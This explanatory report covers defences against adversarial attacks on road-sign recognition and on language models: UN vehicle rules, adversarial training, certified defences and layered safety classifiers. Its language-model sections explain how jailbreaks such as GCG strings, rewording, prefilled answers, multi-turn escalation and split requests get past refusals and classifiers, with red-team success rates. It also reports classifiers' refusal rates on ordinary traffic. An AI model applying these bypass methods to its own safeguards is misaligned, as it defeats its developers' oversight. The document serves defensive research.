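A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Under the UN rules, it must show that the system is free from unreasonable risk. The main claim might be that the car stops at stop signs reliably enough. The supporting argument could be that the car would drive through a stop sign only if the camera and the map both missed it. The evidence would include camera tests in rain, glare and darkness, and records of how often the map is out of date. A reviewer can challenge the claim, the argument and the evidence separately.

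Results from rain and glare don't show how the camera copes with a pattern designed to defeat it. To cover stickers, the manufacturer would need a further claim, for instance that no pattern an attacker could plausibly find will make the car run a stop sign. The natural evidence for this claim would be that a skilled team tried to make such a pattern and failed. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because another team with more time or a better idea might succeed.

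In *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) point out that fine-tuning a neural network changes its weights and makes earlier proofs and validations obsolete. They don't expect formal proofs of safety for systems this complex, and argue that assurance has to rely largely on data. A manufacturer that retrains its detector to resist one sticker would need to repeat all its other tests, including those for rain and glare.

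#### The operational design domain

The claims in a safety case apply only within the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is designed to work. According to Sidley, the manufacturer has to describe the domain's geographical limits, types of road, speed limits, weather, lighting and other traffic. The manufacturer can therefore keep its vehicles out of conditions they can't handle, such as heavy snow.

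Manufacturers can't easily exclude attacks from a car's operational design domain the way they can exclude snow. A car can detect snow and stop driving itself, but it would have to detect an attack before it could stop because of one. A stickered sign on a sunny street is well within most operational design domains, so the ordinary duty to detect and respond to relevant objects applies to it.

That duty may cover more than the cybersecurity rules do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that the system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. AUTOCRYPT describes the aim as preventing reasonably foreseeable and preventable injuries. Researchers have published sticker attacks since 2017, so manufacturers can hardly call them unforeseeable, and a competent driver would stop at a sign with a few stickers on it. On this reading, a car that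 runs the sign fails to meet the duty, whatever the cause. But an approval authority would have to accept this argument, and a broad duty is easy to overlook when no test checks for it.

The rules also restrict needless stops, because an automated car must not disrupt traffic unreasonably. A manufacturer therefore can't counter hiding attacks simply by making the car brake whenever anything looks odd.

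#### Testing and reporting

Authorities can run their own confirmatory tests, which draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs allows inside the operational design domain, at its edge or outside it. The assessor may choose scenarios using the system's description and the claims in the safety case. If the safety case doesn't cover stickers, the assessor may have little reason to test them. If the system contributes to a collision during testing, the manufacturer must find the root cause and show that it has addressed that cause before approval.

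After approval, the manufacturer has to report safety-related events. A proposal described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would widen the description of reportable security incidents from a compromised electronic control unit to any identified cybersecurity threat to a safety-relevant control unit. A control unit that receives a false reading because of a sticker isn't compromised, but it may be under threat, so the wider wording would make it easier to argue that manufacturers have to report sticker attacks.

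Other proposals do consider frequency. SAE suggested guidance that would treat a performance problem as an unreasonable risk only after an analysis of its frequency and severity. That suits a detector that performs poorly at dusk, but a sign attack seen once in a whole fleet would score very low on frequency, even if anyone could repeat it the next day.

The European Commission has also presented indicators for monitoring how safely automated cars drive. According to GlobalAutoRegs, researchers tested them on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a dataset of ordinary driving. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. This indicator might register a car that brakes hard in traffic for a false sign, but it would miss one that reads 35 mph as 85 mph and speeds up on an empty road, because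 there is no vehicle ahead to measure the distance to.

### Falling back to a safe state

When an automated car can't continue safely, it has to reach a safe state, usually a controlled stop. The UN rules call this state a mitigated risk condition. Some automated driving features rely on a person in the car, the fallback user, to take over on request. If that person is missing or doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a safe state, as AUTOCRYPT explains. Features designed to work without a fallback user must reach a safe state without human help.

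A British paper from September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, discusses reasons for entering a mitigated risk condition, including collisions, faults, leaving the operational design domain, a remote command and a failed handover to the user. The summary does not list attacks on perception. Such an attack could trigger the fallback indirectly, but only if the car detects a problem, which is likely if the attack disables a camera but unlikely if it puts stickers on a sign.

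Ullrich and colleagues describe out-of-distribution detection, in which software looks for less obvious signs of trouble by checking whether the data a car meets in use resemble the data its network learned from. An unusual pattern on a sign might trigger it. A more sensitive check would catch more attacks, but it would also make the car stop for more harmless oddities and give attackers an easy way to stop cars on purpose. Stopping is usually safer than driving without reliable perception, but not in the fast lane of a motorway.

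### Which texts are binding

Regulation 185 can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. Under a notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, governments have six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of the parties to the underlying agreement do so. UN News reported in June that the new rules would enter into force in about a month, which was too early for Regulation 185.

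| Text | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/SAE 21434, ISO/PAS 8800, UL 4600 | Voluntary standards |
| UN Regulation 155 | Required for approval in the countries that apply it, including those of the EU |
| UN Regulation 185 | Adopted, but still open to objections |
| Global Technical Regulation 26 | Each country decides how much of it to put into national law |
| Guidance on the two new UN texts | Explains the rules without adding obligations |

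Voluntary standards can influence vehicle approval. UNECE's Regulation 155 requires approval authorities to employ people who know automotive risk assessment, and gives ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/SAE 21434 as examples of relevant knowledge.

Countries are handling the global version differently. China told the forum that its national regulation builds on the draft and adds more detailed provisions. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that a country that can't adopt such a regulation must notify the forum and give its reasons. Sidley's lawyers point out that the draft is less prescriptive than a typical American vehicle standard, which federal law requires to be specific and objective. They think the United States will almost certainly not write the text into its own rules. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance and taking public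 comments until July 2027. The possible chapters include safety cases, work zones and emergency responders, but no chapter title mentions cybersecurity or attacks.

The EU AI Act of 2024 is more explicit about attacks than any of the UN texts. Its requirements for high-risk AI include measures, where appropriate, against inputs designed to make a model err, and it names adversarial examples. The Act applies these requirements to vehicles only indirectly, although Pavlitska and colleagues list automated driving among the applications they cover. It leaves cars to the EU's existing vehicle legislation, and obliges the Commission to take the requirements into account when it writes detailed rules on automated vehicles under that legislation. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), on the approval of fully automated vehicles, is part of that legislation.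 A carmaker would therefore have a duty to resist adversarial examples only if the Commission wrote one into rules of this kind.

### How far attacks shaped the rules

UL 4600 and the AI Act are the clearest evidence that research on adversarial examples has influenced safety rules, because both mention such examples explicitly. ISO/PAS 8800 covers robustness in general, which matters for dirty lenses and bad weather as well as attacks.

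Regulation 155 mentions physical tampering with sensors, but its example is a magnet in a gearbox. Governments agreed on the original text in 2020, the year McAfee published its tape test. After three supplements, the annex still had no entry for altered signs, projected images or printed patterns. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the amendments on the UN cybersecurity task force's agenda in September 2026 concerned vehicles built in several stages, separately approved components and remote operation.

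The automated driving rules seem to owe much more to crashes, faults and difficult traffic than to attacks on perception. Neither NHTSA's list of the draft's contents nor Sidley's longer account includes a requirement specific to such attacks. One could still be added, because governments have begun a second phase of work. At a meeting in October 2026, Japan proposed examining whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, since it is hard to trace why such a system made a decision or to reproduce its mistakes. The United Kingdom pointed out that Regulation 185 has no provisions for assessing some of its requirements. Both concerns apply to sticker attacks. For example, an investigator who can't trace a wrong decision may never learn that a sticker caused it.

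## Adversarial training and mathematical guarantees, for images and for text

Extra sensors, maps and safe states leave the neural network itself as easy to fool as before. Researchers have two main ways to make it harder to fool. In adversarial training, they generate attacks while the network learns and train it to resist them. In a certified defence, they prove mathematically that no attack within a stated limit can change the output. Researchers first developed both methods for images and later adapted them to text.

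### Training on attacks

Ordinary training looks for the weights $\theta$ that give the smallest average loss on a set of examples. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) added an attacker to the calculation:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ is its correct label, and $\delta$ is a change of at most $\varepsilon$ to each pixel value. The maximum inside the brackets is the attack, a search for the change that raises the loss most. The minimum outside is the training, which adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked image. The program alternates between the two. Each attack takes several passes through the network, so adversarial training needs several times as much computation as ordinary training.

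It also costs accuracy, because the network gives up some patterns that help it with clean images. The usual benchmark is CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs of ten kinds of object, with $\varepsilon$ set to 8/255, or about 3% of a pixel's range. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The most robust model on the CIFAR-10 test labels 75.3% of images correctly under a standard set of attacks and 93.6% when nobody attacks. The best ordinary model gets 99.5% of unattacked images right, so the robust model makes about 13 times as many mistakes in normal use. (*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks another model of the same design first on the leaderboard that Bunzel used, so the order at the top is uncertain.)

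The loss of accuracy is larger on ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 kinds of object, even though the test lets the attacker change images only half as much. The ten most robust models average 77.9% on unattacked images, 13 percentage points below the best ordinary model. Some of that gap comes from robust models using weaker designs. When Bunzel compared all 30 robust ImageNet models with ordinary networks of the same design, the average loss was 8.5 points.

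These scores are also a poor guide to attacks on road signs, because the benchmark changes every pixel slightly, while a sticker changes a few pixels completely. A network can resist the changes it trained on and still fail on others. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. Worst-case accuracy in those tests fell below random guessing. Adversarial training also did little to stop Cao and colleagues' altered cones.

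### Training language models to resist jailbreaks

The same formula works for a language model if the inner search looks for jailbreaks, but searching over text is slow. GCG, a widely used method, computes a string of about 20 tokens that the attacker adds to a request. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that this takes 500 steps of 512 model queries each, or 256,000 queries for one string.

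Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tested R2D2, a version of the small open model Mistral 7B already adversarially trained against GCG. They compared it with a Mistral model that had ordinary safety training and with their own method, circuit breakers. The table gives attack success rates, except in the last row.

| Test | Ordinary safety training | R2D2 | Circuit breakers |
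|---|---|---|---|
| Computed string (GCG) | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% |
| Another model rewords the request (PAIR) | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% |
| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% |
| Average of ten tests | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% |
| Conversation quality (MT-Bench, out of 10) | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 |

R2D2 resisted the attack it had trained on, but rewording the request jailbroke it nearly as easily as it did the ordinary model. R2D2 was also noticeably worse at conversation, though this may be partly because it had been through fewer kinds of training than the other two models.

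Latent adversarial training avoids the slow search over text by disturbing the model's internal state, which consists of numbers that a program can change in small steps. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) applied it to jailbreaks. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives the formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{\|\delta\|_2<r}\; L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big)-L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big)$$

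The early layers $f_\theta$ turn the prompt $x$ into an internal state, and the later layers $g_\theta$ turn that state into an answer. The attacker's disturbance $\delta$ makes the harmless answer $y$ less likely and the harmful answer $\tilde y$ more likely, and training adjusts the model to counteract both effects. The developer chooses the limit $r$ on the size of $\delta$, and a real jailbreak may move the internal state further than $r$.

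Circuit breakers train a model on harmful answers instead of on attacks. Zou and colleagues collected texts in which a model gives harmful help, along with ordinary conversations. They retrained the model so that its internal states on the harmful texts had as little as possible in common with the original ones, while its states on ordinary conversations stayed the same. A model that starts a harmful answer then tends to break off or produce nonsense. Zou and colleagues argue that this should work however the attacker gets the answer started. On a second model, Llama 3 8B, the method cut the average attack success rate from 38.1% to 3.8% with almost no loss of ability.

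Later tests gave mixed results. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024), which uses a model that mass-produces strings like GCG's, got past circuit breakers on only 10 of 520 requests. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) raised one attack's success rate from 15.7% on one model and 9.6% on the other to 100% on both. That attack directly changes the numbers that represent the prompt, so it needs the model's weights, and the result may not correspond to any text a user could type. The attack also succeeded every time against three models without circuit breakers.

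Circuit breakers showed a more practical weakness in multi-turn conversations. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) used Crescendo, an attack that starts with innocent questions and escalates over several messages. An automated judge scored 54.2% of attempts against the circuit-breaker model as successful, only slightly fewer than against the original model. The judge made some mistakes, so the researchers also carried out five of the attacks by hand to confirm that they worked. Nasr and colleagues later included circuit breakers among 12 defences that they bypassed with adaptive attacks.

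Leading models now resist rewording far better than R2D2 did. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested three Anthropic models with two families of automated attacks that reword or reframe requests. The attacks succeeded 2.72% of the time against Fable 5, 5.76% against Opus 4.8 and 8.19% against Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 is the newest of the three, so a newer model can be easier to jailbreak than its predecessor. The study can't show how much of the models' resistance comes from adversarial training.

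### Covering a patch with masks

Adversarial training provides no assurance against an attack that nobody has tried. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) aims to provide that assurance for image classifiers. It assumes that the attacker adds one square patch no larger than a known size. The patch can be anywhere in the image and contain anything, and the attacker can know every detail of the defence.

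PatchCleanser covers up the patch without knowing where it is. Suppose the patch is at most $p$ pixels wide. The program moves a square mask across the image in steps of $s$ pixels. If the mask is

$$m=p+s-1$$

pixels wide, any patch that sticks out beyond one mask lies entirely under the next. For an image 224 pixels wide and a patch of 32 pixels, which covers 2% of the image, six positions in each direction are enough with $s=33$ and $m=64$. That makes 36 masks, each hiding about 8% of the image. The program then works as follows:

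1. It applies each mask in turn and has the classifier label the masked image. If all 36 labels agree, it returns that label.
2. If they disagree, it examines each label that differs from the majority. It keeps the mask that produced that label in place and adds every mask in turn as a second one. If all the two-mask labels match the dissenting label, it returns that label.
3. If no dissenting label passes this test, it returns the majority label.

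The proof requires the classifier to label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. With 36 masks there are 666 pairs, counting each mask paired with itself. Suppose the classifier meets this condition and an attacker adds a patch. At least one mask covers the patch, so at least one label in the first round is correct, and the labels can't unanimously agree on a wrong answer. A wrong dissenting label can't pass the second round, because one of the second masks will cover the patch and produce the correct label. But a correct label from a mask that covers the patch always passes, since the input is then just the clean image under two masks. If the majority is wrong, the program finds the correct label among the dissenters.

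With a strong ImageNet classifier, PatchCleanser labelled 83.9% of clean images correctly, compared with 84.8% for the classifier alone. It certified 62.1% of images against a square patch covering 2% of the picture, meaning that no such patch can cause a wrong label on those images. The share fell to 20.5% for a patch covering a quarter of the picture. Relaxing the assumptions about the patch's shape and number also lowered the share. In a test on 500 images, it was 68.2% against a square covering 1% of the picture, 49.8% against any rectangle of that area and 45.8% against two such squares.

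The method took 672 milliseconds per image, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 9 metres. Using fewer, larger masks cut this to 79 milliseconds but lowered the certified share to 44.3%. That share is measured on a test set. Certifying an image requires its correct label, which a car doesn't have, so the car can't determine whether the guarantee applies to the sign in front of it.

### Road signs and later versions

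Road signs are especially difficult for this method because a mask can hide the one detail that tells two signs apart. Signs for 30, 50 and 80 km/h, for example, look the same with the digits covered. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied PatchCleanser to German road signs with patches covering 2.4% of the picture. If a 75-centimetre sign filled the picture, the patch would be about 12 centimetres wide. An ordinarily trained classifier reached a certified accuracy of only 4.8%, and a smaller network in the study had none of its 651 speed limit images certified.

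Saxena and colleagues then trained the classifier on images covered by pairs of PatchCleanser's masks, choosing masks near the centre more often. Certified accuracy rose to 60.0%, while accuracy on clean signs with the defence running fell from 96.1% to 93.7%. Under computed patches, the retrained classifier with the defence got 85.7% of signs right, compared with 76.6% for an ordinary classifier without it. Those patches targeted the undefended classifiers, so a patch designed against the defence could lower accuracy further, though not below the certified 60.0%. The team used digital patches on 2,000 images and trained each model once.

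Among other successors, *PatchCURE* (2023) is designed to need less computation, and *CertMask* (2025) to find the best arrangement of masks. *MRCert* (2026) describes a weaker alternative, certified detection, in which the program raises a warning if any masked copy gets a different label from the unmasked image. Xiang and colleagues found that an earlier detection method could certify up to 74.3% of ImageNet images, more than PatchCleanser. But an attacker can set off the warning at will, which would halt any car that stops at every warning.

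All these methods return labels for a picture, while a car's object detector must also find where each object is. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends PatchCleanser to pictures with several labels, such as "car" and "pedestrian" together, but doesn't locate the objects. A carmaker could run PatchCleanser on the cropped picture of a sign after the detector has found it. That might stop an attacker from getting a 35 sign classified as an 85, but it can't help when a hiding attack keeps the detector from finding the sign.

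### Erasing tokens from a prompt

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar idea to text. Its method, erase-and-check, uses a filter, a separate model that labels prompts as harmful or harmless. The method deletes tokens from the prompt in many ways and runs the filter on the full prompt and every shortened version. If the filter labels any of them harmful, the method rejects the prompt.

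If an attacker disguises a harmful request by adding up to $d$ tokens, one of the shortened versions is the original request, much as one of PatchCleanser's masks covers the patch. If the filter flags the original request, erase-and-check is certain to reject the disguised one. A single flag is enough, whereas PatchCleanser needs agreement, because jailbreakers try to make harmful requests look harmless and hardly any user tries the reverse.

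The cost depends on where the attacker may add tokens. The harmful requests in the study averaged 16 tokens, so with 20 added tokens the prompt has $n=36$. Allowing for up to $d=20$ deletions requires this many checks:

| Where the attacker adds tokens | Number of checks | For $n=36$, $d=20$ |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | $d+1$ | 21 |
| In one block, anywhere | $1+\sum_{i=1}^{d}(n-i+1)$ | 531 |
| Scattered anywhere | $\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{n}{i}$ | about 55 billion |

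Even with a limit of six scattered tokens, the same prompt requires about 2.4 million checks. Using a small, fast filter on one data-centre processor, Kumar and colleagues took 0.3 seconds per prompt to check for a block of up to 30 tokens. Checking for up to six scattered tokens took 28 seconds on average, on harmless prompts of only about 14 tokens.

The guarantee covers only the harmful requests that the filter flags. A filter built on the language model Llama 2 flagged 92% of them, and the smaller filter, trained for the task, flagged all 120 in its test. When the program allowed for 20 added tokens at the end of a prompt, it accepted 97% of harmless prompts with the Llama 2 filter and 98% with the smaller one.

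However, those harmless prompts were easy ones that ChatGPT had written about topics like Halloween and the economics of supply and demand. Erase-and-check can wrongly reject harder ones. If someone asks "How do I build a bomb disposal robot?", deleting the last few tokens leaves "How do I build a bomb". A good filter has to flag that, so erase-and-check rejects the whole question. A better filter can't solve this, because the method's guarantee depends on the same deletions that cause the false alarm.

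### Random changes and voting

Randomised smoothing tests a random sample of altered inputs instead of checking every possible one. For images, the program adds random noise to many copies and returns the most common label. Let $p_A$ be the share of noisy copies of the clean image that get the correct label, and let $\sigma$ be the strength of the noise. If an attacker changes the image by a total distance $d$, the correct label's share is still at least

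$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{d}{\sigma}\Big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The label is safe as long as this share stays above one half. If $p_A$ is 99%, no change smaller than about $2.3\sigma$ can alter the result.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that this doesn't carry over directly to text, because a program can't add a little noise to a token. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) instead blank out tokens or replace them at random. They then run a harmful-prompt detector on the altered copies and measure how often it flags them.

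With blanking, the reasoning is close to PatchCleanser's. Suppose the program blanks each token with probability $\beta$ and the attacker has changed $d$ tokens. In a share $\beta^d$ of the copies, every changed token is blank, and nothing distinguishes the attacked prompt from the original. If the detector flags a share $p_A$ of the original's copies, it must flag at least

$$p_A-(1-\beta^d)$$

of the attacked prompt's copies. With $\beta=0.1$ and two changed tokens, only 1% of copies are certain to match. Even a detector that flags every copy of the original can therefore guarantee flags on only 1% of the attacked copies.

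Chen and colleagues set a very low alarm threshold so that such small shares count. Their system treats a prompt as harmful if the detector flags at least 0.0046% of its copies, or 46 in a million. Even at this threshold, blanking with $\beta=0.1$ can't certify more than four changed tokens, because $0.1^5$ is below the threshold. With random replacement, a detector based on OpenAI's GPT-4o could withstand an average of 2.02 changed tokens across 50 short harmful requests. Certifying each request took a million samples. In a smaller comparison, raising the threshold to 10% reduced the average to zero. The team chose the low threshold using harmless prompts but didn't independently measure how many false alarms it would cause.

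A much larger guarantee might not be desirable, since changing a few words can make a harmful request harmless. According to the researchers' annotations, requests were certain to stay harmful through only 2.12 token changes on average. A detector certified well beyond that would also flag some requests that were no longer harmful.

SmoothLLM, an earlier defence, alters random characters in several copies of a prompt and follows the majority of the model's responses. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the chance that it stops a jailbreak:

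$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

Here $N$ is the number of copies and $\alpha$ is the chance that the jailbreak fails on any one of them. With ten copies, an $\alpha$ of 0.8 gives 99.4% protection, but an $\alpha$ of 0.4 gives only 37%. To calculate $\alpha$, SmoothLLM's certificate assumes that a jailbreak always fails once a certain number of characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) finds that this assumption rarely holds and that success rates fall gradually as more characters change. A few typing errors may stop a computed string of odd tokens from working, but a jailbreak written as a story in plain English is still readable.

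### Attacks without a size limit

A limit on size makes sense for a sticker because the sign has a fixed area and a larger sticker is easier to notice. Once the sticker covers most of the sign, human drivers can't read the sign either. A jailbreaker faces no comparable constraint on length, so if a defence allows for 20 added tokens, the attacker can add 21 or 1,000.

Many jailbreaks also alter the original request. A paraphrase can replace nearly every token, so deleting tokens can't recover the original, and it changes far more tokens than Chen and colleagues could certify. A role-play may both reword the request and surround it with hundreds of tokens. If someone splits a request into ten innocent-looking questions, no single message contains anything for the filter to flag. Crescendo works similarly, so guarantees that apply to one message at a time don't cover it.

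Counting tokens is a poor way to measure how much a text has changed, and Chen and colleagues suggest that future guarantees may need to be based on meaning. Such a guarantee could cover every text that makes the same request. But a program that could reliably recognise the same request in any wording would already be an almost perfect filter, so the guarantee would add little.

Image guarantees have similar gaps. PatchCleanser's guarantee covers small patches, so it doesn't apply to coloured light across a whole sign. It also doesn't cover a phantom sign on a bare wall, because PatchCleanser recovers the label of a real object and the wall has no real sign on it. Still, a small sticker is a realistic attack on a car, and the guarantee fits that attack well. Guarantees for language models are a worse fit for the most important attacks, because they assume that the original wording stays in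 the prompt. Most of the successful attacks against the Anthropic models came from programs that kept revising their prompts, and these programs don't need to keep the original wording.

All of these guarantees come from research experiments. Chen and colleagues built their GPT-4o detector themselves, so it isn't a safeguard that OpenAI runs. Chen, Xiang, Saxena, Kumar and their colleagues don't report that any carmaker or AI laboratory uses a certified defence in a product. A company could be using one without announcing it, but it would need a lot of computing. A carmaker would have to fit hundreds of milliseconds of computing per image into a moving car, and a chatbot provider might run hundreds of filter checks on every message to stop one narrow kind of jailbreak.

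## Classifiers placed around a language model

The filters that AI companies deploy come with no mathematical guarantee. Besides training a model to refuse, a company can run separate classifiers that check what the user writes and what the model answers. As with a car's extra sensors, the hope is that an attack that gets past one layer will fail at the next. The benefit depends on how often one attack gets past every layer, which few published tests measure.

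### From a written list to a trained filter

The best-documented system comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which is designed to block detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a plain-English list of the kinds of content the filter should allow and block. Anthropic's shorter account, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

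The developers turn the list into a filter in several steps:

1. A language model without safety training writes requests in every category on the list, harmless as well as harmful, and then answers them.
2. Programs multiply these examples by translating and rewording them and by recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks. A model also generates new attacks.
3. The developers add a pool of ordinary harmless text and train two classifiers on the whole collection. Both classifiers are themselves language models.

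The input classifier checks the prompt. The output classifier scores the answer after every token, and the system cuts the answer off as soon as the score passes a threshold. To make this work early in an answer, Sharma and colleagues train the output classifier to minimise

$$\lambda\,L_{\text{next}}+\sum_{k=1}^{T}L_{\text{harm}}(y,\,p_k)$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the complete answer of $T$ tokens is harmful and 0 if it isn't. After $k$ tokens, the classifier estimates the probability $p_k$ that the complete answer will be harmful, and $L_{\text{harm}}$ grows as that estimate moves away from $y$. The sum covers every $k$, so the loss is larger when the classifier recognizes harm later. The term $L_{\text{next}}$ is the usual next-token prediction loss, which limits overfitting. During training, the developers gradually replace $p_k$ with the highest estimate so far, because in real use the system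 can't undo a decision to stop.

If a new danger appears, the developers can edit the list and generate new examples without collecting any by hand. Sharma and colleagues compare the layers to slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places. The image comes from *Human Error*, a 1990 book by the psychologist James Reason, so this argument for layers, like the one for sensor fusion, came from work on accidents.

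### Thousands of hours of attempts

Anthropic tested a prototype by red-teaming, in which people try to break a system so that its developers can find the weaknesses. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it over two months and could earn up to $15,000. They had to find one method that made the model answer ten forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail a model without safeguards would give, and none of them succeeded. One reported attack seemed to work, but it had exploited a bug in the way Anthropic had installed the classifiers, which is the kind of malfunction ISO 26262 covers in cars.

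The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, which makes its resistance much less impressive. For a second version, aimed at chemical weapons, the team used smaller classifiers and a longer list of allowed content. This version cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It increased computation by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. The extra refusals amount to about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, too few to be statistically significant.

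In a week-long public test in February 2025, 339 participants then spent about 3,700 hours trying to get the system to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Four participants got detailed answers to all eight, all in the last two days. Anthropic judged one of their methods a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case. The participants had two advantages over a real attacker. An automatic grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic didn't patch the classifiers during the week.

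Universal jailbreaks matter most because making a weapon takes many steps. In a simplified model, Sharma and colleagues assume an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers at all ten steps is $0.6^{10}$, or 0.6%. The attacker has to succeed every time, as with hiding a road sign from an approaching car. A universal jailbreak removes most of this protection because a method that works at one step will probably work at the next.

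### Judging whole exchanges

The first design used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Further red-teaming showed that this left gaps. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the prompt that produced it. This took 50% more compute, so they added a smaller classifier that screened every exchange first and passed on only the tenth it found suspicious.

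In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a very small classifier that uses numbers the protected model computes anyway as it writes. For each token $t$, the probe calculates

$$z_t=W^{\top}\psi_t+b$$

where $\psi_t$ is the list of internal values from all the model's layers, and training sets the weights $W$ and the constant $b$. The system averages $z_t$ over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word can't set it off, much as a car might ignore a sign that appears in a single frame. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues put the cost of a probe at about 377,000 operations per token. Even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

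The probe passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a separate exchange classifier, and the final score combines the two:

$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The table compares the four designs. An attack is high-risk if it got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards gives.

| Design | High-risk attacks found | Red-team attempts | Refusals on real traffic | Relative computing cost |
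|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The last design looks nearly four times as robust as the first, but the counts are small. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce an average of 3.7 high-risk attacks, and there would be one or none about 12% of the time. The three newer designs together let through 8 high-risk attacks in about 993,000 attempts, less than half the first design's rate. This combined result is better evidence that judging whole exchanges helps, although Anthropic also changed the rewards and half the questions between campaigns.

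No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final design in an estimated 1,736 hours. None of the paid participants found one for the two-classifier sequence either, but experts outside the bounty programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the earlier paper. But their own rebuilt version of the first design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The clearest gain is in efficiency. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the final system adds only about 1% to the computing needed to run the model.

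### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Several fast classifiers, some using the model's internal activity, check whether a conversation touches one of these subjects. If any of them flags it, a slower model trained to reason about safety rules decides whether the answer falls into a forbidden category and, if so, blocks it. In higher-risk uses, other classifiers monitor the model's internal activity for signs of a harmful answer. If they detect any, the system pauses the text on the user's screen until a second check blocks the answer or lets it continue.

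OpenAI and Anthropic both use the later stage mainly to remove false alarms. Anthropic's probe passes on about 110 times as many exchanges as the system refuses. Like a pair of sensors that must agree, the system blocks an answer only if both stages flag it, so an attacker needs to get past only one. Because the second stage can't catch an attack that the first doesn't pass on, the developers make the first stage very sensitive.

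### How often the layers fail together

The layers are likely to share weaknesses because they all process the same conversation. In Anthropic's prototype, both classifiers also started as copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model they were protecting, and were trained on examples generated from the same list. If the list left out a danger, neither classifier was trained to flag it.

Sharma and colleagues give the figures needed for a rough estimate. They took a tenth of the red team's prompts and added the layers one at a time:

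| Protection | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Most prompts failed even without protection, probably because the participants had reworded the questions until they no longer asked for anything harmful. Of the attacks that got past the safety training, the input classifier missed about one in seven, and both classifiers together missed 3.6%. Assuming the output classifier alone would also miss one in seven, the two together would miss only 2% if their misses were independent. The formula for common-cause failures in sensors then gives a value of roughly 15% for $\beta$, the fraction of each classifier's misses that have a shared cause. With that $\beta$, reducing each classifier's miss rate tenfold would reduce joint misses about sixteenfold, rather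 than the hundredfold expected from independent classifiers. The estimate could be well off, because it assumes the two classifiers are equally strong and uses rounded percentages.

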